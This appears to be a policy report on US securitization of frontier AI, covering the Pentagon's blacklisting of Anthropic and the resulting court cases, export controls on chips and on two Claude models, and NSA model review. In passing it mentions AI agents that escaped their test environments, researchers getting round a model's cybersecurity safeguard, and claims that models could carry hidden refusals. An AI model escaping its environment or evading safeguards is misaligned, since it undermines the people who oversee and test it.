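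Even so, the choice changed who led the discussion. In June the main figures in White House AI policy were Bessent, Wiles and an economic adviser, Ryan Baasch (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). By October Clayton, an intelligence chief, was leading what DiMolfetta calls broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions (*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). In November he was also due to lead the White House cyber office until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026). Axios wrote in December that the NSA's unpublicised work on models almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Clayton. That is an inference about motive, but if it is correct, Clayton's background in finance explains less of the appointment.

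The Force has no legal powers, but companies still have reason to heed it because its leaders keep the powers of their own agencies. When Trump appointed him, Ferguson was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments, and Michael helps to run a department that buys their products. The companies signed the accord without a timetable but had accepted one within two months. Some of that pressure comes from civilian law, however, so companies facing the same investigation might have agreed to the same dates if the FTC chairman had led the group.

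The government would be perhaps twice as likely to put an intelligence chief in charge of the Force if it had securitized frontier AI as if it only wanted to coordinate policy. This is modest evidence of securitization, and it would be weaker if Clayton's role ended when he left office. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027. A recommendation to require the NSA's consent before a release would be strong evidence of securitization, while returning model testing to a properly staffed CAISI would be evidence against it.

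## Military contracts and the exclusion of Anthropic

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI developers: OpenAI in June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. In March 2026 it declared Anthropic a risk to national security. The agreements were ordinary defence work, but the exclusion of Anthropic is harder to classify, and two federal courts have disagreed about the government's motives.

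### What the agreements were worth

The $200 million was a ceiling on what the Pentagon could spend under each agreement. The government commits money in stages by obligating it, which means setting it aside for a particular contract. In its notice of OpenAI's agreement, the Pentagon put the first obligation at just under $2 million, about 1% of the ceiling. The four ceilings total $800 million, but the Pentagon may have spent far less.

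Even the full amount would have been small compared with the developers' other income. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), so it could bring in about $100 million a year. Anthropic said that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year by August 2025, so the Pentagon's share was at most 2%. OpenAI's revenue was then about $10 billion a year and its agreement was due to last about a year, so the Pentagon's share of its revenue was also at most about 2%. Either company could have lost its contract without changing what it built for other customers.

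Later deals differed from earlier ones more in their terms than in their value. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, to supply its model Claude to all three branches of government. In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". OpenAI signed another deal in late February. By April, according to news reports cited in the court order, the NSA and NASA were deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, although the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company.

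Like the contract in the worked example, such purchases barely help distinguish between the three explanations. The "any lawful use" rule is more informative than the amounts spent, because it settles who decides how the state may use a model. But it applies only to the Pentagon's own contracts, so a developer can still set whatever limits it likes for civilian customers.

### How the dispute unfolded

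Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a looser policy than the one for the public. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision, and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

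In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

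The relationship suffered when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use.

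Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the federal personnel office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had cut off Claude. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against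 Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that OpenAI reached its new deal with the Pentagon hours after the ban.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws written for saboteurs and spies

A supply-chain risk designation is a legal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it excludes the supplier from certain contracts. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, which differ in whom they cover and how broadly they apply.

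Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains exposed military networks to attack. The law is aimed at an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions named foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The secretary may exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, such as those that run weapons or carry military commands, but must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and explain the finding to Congress. The law gives the secretary no power over other agencies' purchases or contractors' unrelated business.

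The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress passed it amid concern about the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Its wording is broader, since the risk can come from "any person" and includes the possibility that this person will "manipulate" a product to deny its use. It also covers far more of the Pentagon's information technology purchases than the first statute does.

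*DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a guide for contractors by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains how the two statutes differ in practice. Under the first, government lawyers agreed that a contractor could still use Claude as a general tool to write software for a military system. Under the second, a contractor with the relevant clause may not use Claude in performing the contract at all. The contractor must look for any such use, report it within three business days and submit a plan to deal with it within ten. The firm warns that an aggressive reading could prohibit even the general use that the first statute permits.

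### Why the courts reached different results

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review designations under the 2018 law. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged its designation under that law in the D.C. Circuit and everything else in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin heard the case.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | Main reason |
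|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Lin | Blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation for the time being | Anthropic would probably prove unlawful retaliation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to pause the section 4713 designation | One company's losses weighed less than the military's choice of AI during a conflict |
| 27 August | Judge Lin | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim | The government had punished criticism and ignored the limits of section 3252 |
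| 25 September | D.C. Circuit, 2–1 | Upheld the section 4713 designation | The 2018 law requires no bad motive |

By August the government had abandoned much of its original argument. In early March Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It also accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, but still argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Judge Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company, citing their attacks on its "arrogance" and ideology.

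Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped the safeguards in section 3252. He did not discuss any less intrusive measure in his letters to Congress. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while leading the negotiations. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban on all commercial activity. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

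In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a majority that included Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in the sense of the 2018 law, when it trains the model to behave in some ways and not in others. The majority considered the company's good intentions irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also dismissed the fact that Anthropic had no remote switch, because the Pentagon would eventually need new versions and the company would shape each of them. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail.

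The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and the company's campaign for AI regulation was not the cause. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless because Anthropic later put its case to the Pentagon and lost.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Under that reading, the word doesn't cover a supplier that openly enforces a limit in its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

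The rulings are compatible on the two statutes, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. They conflict on motive, because Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial cause of the government's actions. Her account fits the sequence of events better, since the limits had been in force for about two years without any recorded security concern, and the threat of a designation came only after the argument had reached the press. The majority can reply that the Pentagon did not insist on "all lawful uses" until late 2025, so the timing also fits a dispute over that term.

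Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case there, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it, because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to challenge the August judgment too.

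The section 4713 designation is the only measure still in force. It is less clear what happened to Anthropic's $200 million agreement. According to Clearinghouse's summary, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company in March, but government lawyers later told Judge Lin that Anthropic had not lost its federal contracts. She attributed this to her injunction.

### The best case for each side

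The government can argue that an army must know its tools will work. A commander cannot stop mid-operation to ask for a supplier's approval, and Michael said Anthropic had proposed something close to this in December, when it offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called. A developer can train a language model, unlike a jet engine, to refuse a lawful order, and the customer may not discover this in testing. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that such models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. On this view, elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military force, and a private company should not add its own.

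The government can also argue that simply buying another product would not have been enough. Many contractors had built Claude into what they sold to the military, so ending the Pentagon's own contract would have left the model in those systems. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and need not examine every use by every contractor. A critic of the designation granted in Lawfare that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised real concerns about supplier reliability.

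Anthropic's best argument is that it hid nothing. The Pentagon had accepted a contract containing the company's limits, which reflected what Anthropic believed its model could safely do. The Pentagon also tested every version before installing it and decided when to install the next. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A saboteur would not act this way, and officials who believed Anthropic was one would hardly have said the next day that a deal was close. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May the government was defending the label while working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats.

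The opacity argument does not single out Anthropic, because every frontier developer trains its models in ways a customer cannot fully inspect, and any of them could add a hidden refusal. The government replies that only Anthropic had shown a wish to restrict the military. This is a fair reason to prefer another supplier, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic would secretly tamper with a model after stating its limits in public. OpenAI's February agreement weakens the reply further. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful" wording, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

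### Securitization, choice of supplier or leverage

The measures differ so much that a single verdict on the whole episode would mislead.

| Measure | Named threat | Reach beyond defence use | Procedure bypassed | Lasts or spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 agreements | None | None | Some purchasing rules, under a long-standing exemption for prototypes | Similar deals followed |
| Trump's order | A company that tries to dictate to the military | All federal agencies | Notice and a hearing | Blocked by Judge Lin |
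| Hegseth's ban on contractors | The same | All of Anthropic's business with military suppliers | No law authorised it | Blocked by Judge Lin |
| Section 3252 designation | Sabotage by Anthropic | Little | The required risk assessment and reasons | Struck down in August |
| Section 4713 designation | Anthropic's control over how Claude behaves | Little, unless officials read it aggressively | Advance notice | In force since March |

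The Pentagon's decision to stop buying Claude was a customer's choice of supplier. It wanted a contract term that Anthropic refused, and other companies were willing to sell. The designation under section 4713 is harder to classify because it mostly affects work on the Pentagon's own contracts, as ordinary defence rules do, but the government had milder options. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasts the rarely used statute with ordinary procurement channels, which the Pentagon could have used to wind down the relationship.

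The other measures reached well beyond the Pentagon's own purchases, so choice of supplier cannot explain them. Trump's order took away customers with no military role, and Hegseth's ban would have forced military suppliers to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic in all their business. Anthropic estimated that the restrictions together would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the maximum value of its contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. Judge Lin's injunction limited the damage, and Anthropic later raised a record sum when it listed in November.

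Securitization of frontier AI explains these measures poorly, because the government named a supplier as the threat, not the technology. It bought from a direct competitor within hours, accepted that Claude was no more dangerous than other models, and kept seeking access to Anthropic's most powerful one.

Hegseth's complaint included the broader claim that no company should have a veto over military operations, and his January order applied that principle to every AI supplier. But the principle governs only how the armed forces use what they buy. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was a stronger sign of securitization, because forcing a developer to supply its model on the state's terms would have moved authority over a privately built technology to a security body. Hegseth never carried out the threat, and it was hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was too dangerous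 to use.

Leverage is the best explanation. Hegseth presented the designation as the penalty for refusing to sign by a deadline, and Michael kept negotiating after it took effect. Leverage remains the best explanation even if the D.C. Circuit was right about motive, because using a security power to win a contract term is as much leverage as using it to punish criticism. The public ultimatum, the deal with a competitor and the continued talks are together perhaps five times as likely under leverage as under securitization. If the D.C. Circuit majority is more convincing than Judge Lin, that mainly raises the probability of an ordinary choice of supplier, because the majority, too, described a risk from one vendor's conduct.

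Officials have not lifted the section 4713 designation, as they eventually would if they were using it as leverage, but they have not got what they wanted either. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and Anthropic had still not accepted the Pentagon's term. The Commerce Department took separate action against the company under export law that month.

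The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may matter more for frontier AI than the designation. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could apply the same label to any developer whose limits it dislikes. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling leaves all contractors less certain of where they stand. A developer could respond by selling the military a separate version with fewer limits and leaving its civilian models unchanged. But if the Pentagon used the threat of a designation to change how developers train the models they sell to the public, a security body would be governing a civilian product, and the case that frontier AI is being securitized would be much stronger.

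## Export rules, from chips to a named AI model

The Pentagon's designation mainly limits what Anthropic can supply to the armed forces. Export law is broader because it covers goods, software and technical knowledge whether or not a government buys them. Since October 2022 the United States has used export law to keep advanced chips from China. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended it, on paper, to model weights. For 18 days in June 2026 the Trump administration used it to restrict access to two commercial models.

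### How export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of products that have both civilian and military uses. It acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", a legal term for information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

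A company may need a licence because of what it is exporting, who will use it, or what it will be used for. BIS keeps a list of controlled items and the countries to which each one needs a licence. It also restricts certain users and uses, even for items that otherwise need no licence. A company can ship an ordinary laptop to a school in China without a licence, but it needs one if the customer is a Chinese military intelligence unit.

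A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national, which the law treats as an export even inside the United States. If a chip designer in California shows controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats the company as having exported them to India. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US citizens and lawful residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

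BIS usually changes its rules by publishing them. When it wants to act faster, it can send an is-informed letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a specific item. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025 about chip sales to China. In May 2025 BIS also wrote to the main makers of chip-design software, requiring licences for sales to China, and withdrew those letters in July during a trade truce. BIS had therefore already sent is-informed letters about commercial software before 2026, although the earlier letters concerned only China.

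Published export rules also tend to skip the usual public draft. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) notes that the 2018 act allows this. Nearly all export measures would look exceptional by the standards of environmental or labour law, so it is fairer to compare them with each other.

### Chips, weights and a record of reversals

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China chips above set performance levels and the equipment to make them. It named China's military modernisation as the threat. The controls also affected civilians, since Chinese universities could no longer freely buy the best American chips. But they did not restrict which models American developers could train or sell, so they are good evidence that officials feared a rival's AI but weak evidence that they feared the technology itself.

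The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, went further. It capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy, and it put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list. Developers would have needed a licence to copy those weights to data centres in many countries. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation".

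Sources differ on when the rule legally ended. Harvard Law Review treats the May announcement as the rescission. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes it only as a policy of not enforcing the rule. An investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), dates the formal repeal to November 2026. On either account, no developer ever needed a licence under the entry for weights.

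Chip policy has moved in both directions since then. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The following month BIS began reviewing applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

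Officials defended these sales by saying they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is itself a security argument. But a government that believed a chip threatened the country's survival would probably not let a company export it in exchange for a share of the revenue. The sales fit trade bargaining better than securitization.

Another example is the affiliates rule, which BIS published in September 2025 to extend restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to firms they own. That November, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of the truce with China. When the year ended, it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. A control that officials impose and suspend in step with trade talks looks more like leverage over a country than an attempt to remove a danger.

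The latest chip rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, tightened the controls again. It was the government's first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, according to Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

- A data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
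- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Customers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
- Elsewhere, the older licence requirements return for groups of countries that include China and Russia.

This rule is stricter than what BIS had been enforcing, but narrower than the diffusion rule, which required licences almost everywhere. Its authorship is more unusual than its content, because BIS normally drafts its own rules. The press release described this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy (BIS, 2026). This is modest evidence that security officials gained influence over chip exports, though they have always been involved in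 export control and shared the work on this rule with a civilian department.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government testing of new models. The two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for finding and repairing software weaknesses.

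Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the flaw gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, which exposed minor weaknesses that other public models could also find.

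On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Lutnick, the commerce secretary. With immediate effect, it required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The letter also contained a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

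Two weeks later the government made an exception for some users of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement. For the next four days, the Commerce Department chose a commercial model's customers by name, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.

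Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and deal with security risks, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless requests. The company promised designated government partners earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and its own staff and computing power to support the tests. Some of these promises continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

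### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter became public on 16 June. It cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lawyers who analysed the letter found little precedent for its use of either power.

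One departure in the letter was to treat the models themselves as controlled items. The diffusion rule had covered model weights, and earlier rules had covered source code. According to Mayer Brown, the legal definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, when nobody had language models in mind. Information also counts as technology only if someone needs it to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not specify that item.

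The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. When a customer abroad asks Fable 5 a question, the customer receives an answer, but the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

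The government could answer that access to a model can give the technology away. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument because of how the regulations treat ordinary programs. The regulations control the release of source code to foreigners inside the United States but exempt object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that risk does not make the release of object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make the release of a model's answers one.

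The third problem was that the letter applied to every foreign national, while the military intelligence regulation names particular countries. A Canadian accountant therefore needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

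Rozenshtein was less critical and called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he was writing the day before the letter's text came out. He thought a control on weights would fit the law best. Such a control would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including people it needed to repair the flaw, but not its customers. He also suggested that BIS might control dangerous answers, since instructions for a cyberattack could be information that someone needs to use a controlled tool. The published text instead named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

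The directive may also have bypassed a procedure that export law normally requires. In a letter, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The act generally allows chip rules to be issued without public comment, but its section on emerging technologies has its own requirements.

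No court has ruled on whether the directive was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the directive exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. It also argued that a model and its answers are informational materials, which sanctions law protects from certain controls. Legion dropped the case once access returned. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

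The government changed its policy before the courts had settled the matter, as it had in Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption code. This let it keep a legal theory that a judge might have rejected.

### Emergency, leverage or precedent

The four questions show how far the June directive departed from the rules on chips.

| Measure | Named threat | Reach beyond defence use | Procedure bypassed | Lasts or spreads |
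|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls since 2022 | China's military use of advanced computing | Civilian buyers abroad | Little by the standards of export law | In force, but repeatedly loosened and tightened |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Adversaries' access to chips and weights | Buyers in most countries; developers of closed models | Little by the standards of export law | Never enforced; repealed |
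| Directive of 12 June 2026 | Foreign military intelligence | Every user of two commercial models | Possibly the notice process for emerging technologies | 18 days; no second letter is publicly known |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | China's remote use of American chips | Data centres and chip buyers in other countries | Little by the standards of export law | In force |

BIS is part of a civilian department, but it made this decision on national security grounds, so it was acting as a security body when it controlled who could use a civilian product for 18 days.

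The directive may have been an emergency response to a hazard. The warning came from a company with a financial interest in Anthropic's success, so it had no obvious reason to invent a problem. Officials lifted the restriction after Anthropic changed its safeguards and government testers at CAISI examined them. A government that sincerely feared the model's capabilities would have behaved in roughly this way.

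The evidence about the hazard is weaker. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, including the openly available Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. On the most serious task, all eight models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, matched what Fable 5 had done. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but outsiders can check this kind of claim. The results imply that the directive denied foreign spies very little.

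The directive was also poorly matched to the danger. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a hospital in Toronto. The think tank CEPA objected that the shutdown took a defensive tool away from people who protect networks. Officials may have chosen this power because it was the fastest they had, which would explain the mismatch without any hidden motive.

A second possibility is that the government wanted leverage over Anthropic, which was still fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court. Hegseth welcomed the directive as proof that he had been right to remove the company from the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. RUSI argues that Washington was making a public example of Anthropic, although RUSI also sees the directive as part of the securitization of access to frontier AI.

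The terms of the withdrawal count against this explanation. If officials had been using export law to win the Pentagon dispute, the obvious concession to demand was Anthropic's consent to "all lawful uses" of Claude. None of the published commitments mentions military use, and the Pentagon's designation stayed in force. The government instead obtained earlier access to powerful models and more information about their misuse. Officials who feared the technology would want both, so the bargain is better evidence of securitization than of a quarrel with one firm.

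The treatment of OpenAI supports the same conclusion. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was giving its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step, and Axios reports that it had also complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable. OpenAI had signed the contract that Anthropic refused and had no comparable dispute with the administration. If officials had only wanted leverage over Anthropic, they would have had little reason to slow a cooperative competitor.

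The worked example, which involved a similar licence requirement and withdrawal, ended with 43% for securitization, 12% for ordinary defence engagement and 45% for leverage. If the request to OpenAI had a likelihood of 0.5 under securitization and 0.2 under each of the other explanations, adding it raises securitization to 65% and lowers leverage to 27%. No second letter is known from the five months after the withdrawal, which makes securitization less likely. If that absence had a likelihood of 0.5 under securitization, 0.9 under ordinary engagement and 0.8 under leverage, the figures become 53%, 11% and 36%. An observer who gave leverage twice as much weight at the start, because of the Pentagon dispute, would finish with 39% for securitization and 53% for leverage. These likelihoods are rough judgements, and two reasonable people could still disagree about the events of June because they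 had disagreed about those of March.

Whatever the motive, the directive may have set a precedent for the whole industry. Mayer Brown warns that if remote access is an export, BIS could regulate many cloud services, starting with security tools that find flaws in software. It also offers a narrower reading, that BIS was concerned only with the offensive abilities of these two models. Lawyers began preparing clients for the broader reading within days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, for instance, advised companies to find out which foreign employees could reach a frontier model, even indirectly through other software.

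BIS has not publicly built on the theory since then. It could have published a control on any model above a stated level of cyber capability, and Mayer Brown suggests using an existing temporary category on the control list to do this. Such a control would have been much stronger evidence of securitization than a letter to one company, because it would have applied to every developer. When BIS turned to remote access in November, it controlled chips in foreign data centres according to who rents them, which restricts remote computing without declaring remote use an export.

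Developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have since released more capable models than Fable 5, and no release is known to have led to another is-informed letter. This counts against the idea that June began a regular licensing system. Officials may still control releases without such letters, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose a product overnight may agree to a private request. That argument would be unfalsifiable if it rested only on the absence of letters, but OpenAI's limited release is a documented case of such a request, and the rejected models in Axios' December report would be further cases if the report is accurate.

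## Secrecy, model review and the pause on cryptography research

Lawyers could examine the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in detail because its text became public. Two later developments are harder to judge because much of the evidence is secret. The NSA reportedly reviews unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and it reportedly asked AI companies to stop research that could break encryption. In both cases, an observer has to work out who is keeping the evidence secret and what can be inferred without it.

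### Whose secret it is

Governments keep secrets about their own affairs, such as which models they use to plan cyberattacks, and companies guard their model weights and training methods. Armies and companies have always kept secrets of this kind. A government may also ask civilians to keep quiet about something they discovered with private money. Ordinary defence work rarely restricts civilian research in this way, so only this kind of secrecy is strong evidence of securitization.

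Some cases are mixed. Security researchers who find a flaw in widely used software normally tell whoever can repair it and publish later. A company that treats a weakness in encryption this way is following standard professional practice, even if it also tells the government. The best check is who can end the secrecy. If the researchers can publish once they think it is safe, they still control the secrecy. If they need an official's approval to publish, or if officials decide whether the research may continue, a security body is governing civilian science.

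### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), combines government secrets with decisions about commercial products. It presents AI mainly as a source of American strength that also raises "new national security considerations".

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

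The same agencies had to design a voluntary scheme under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building will count as covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The public may have to wait longer than these partners.

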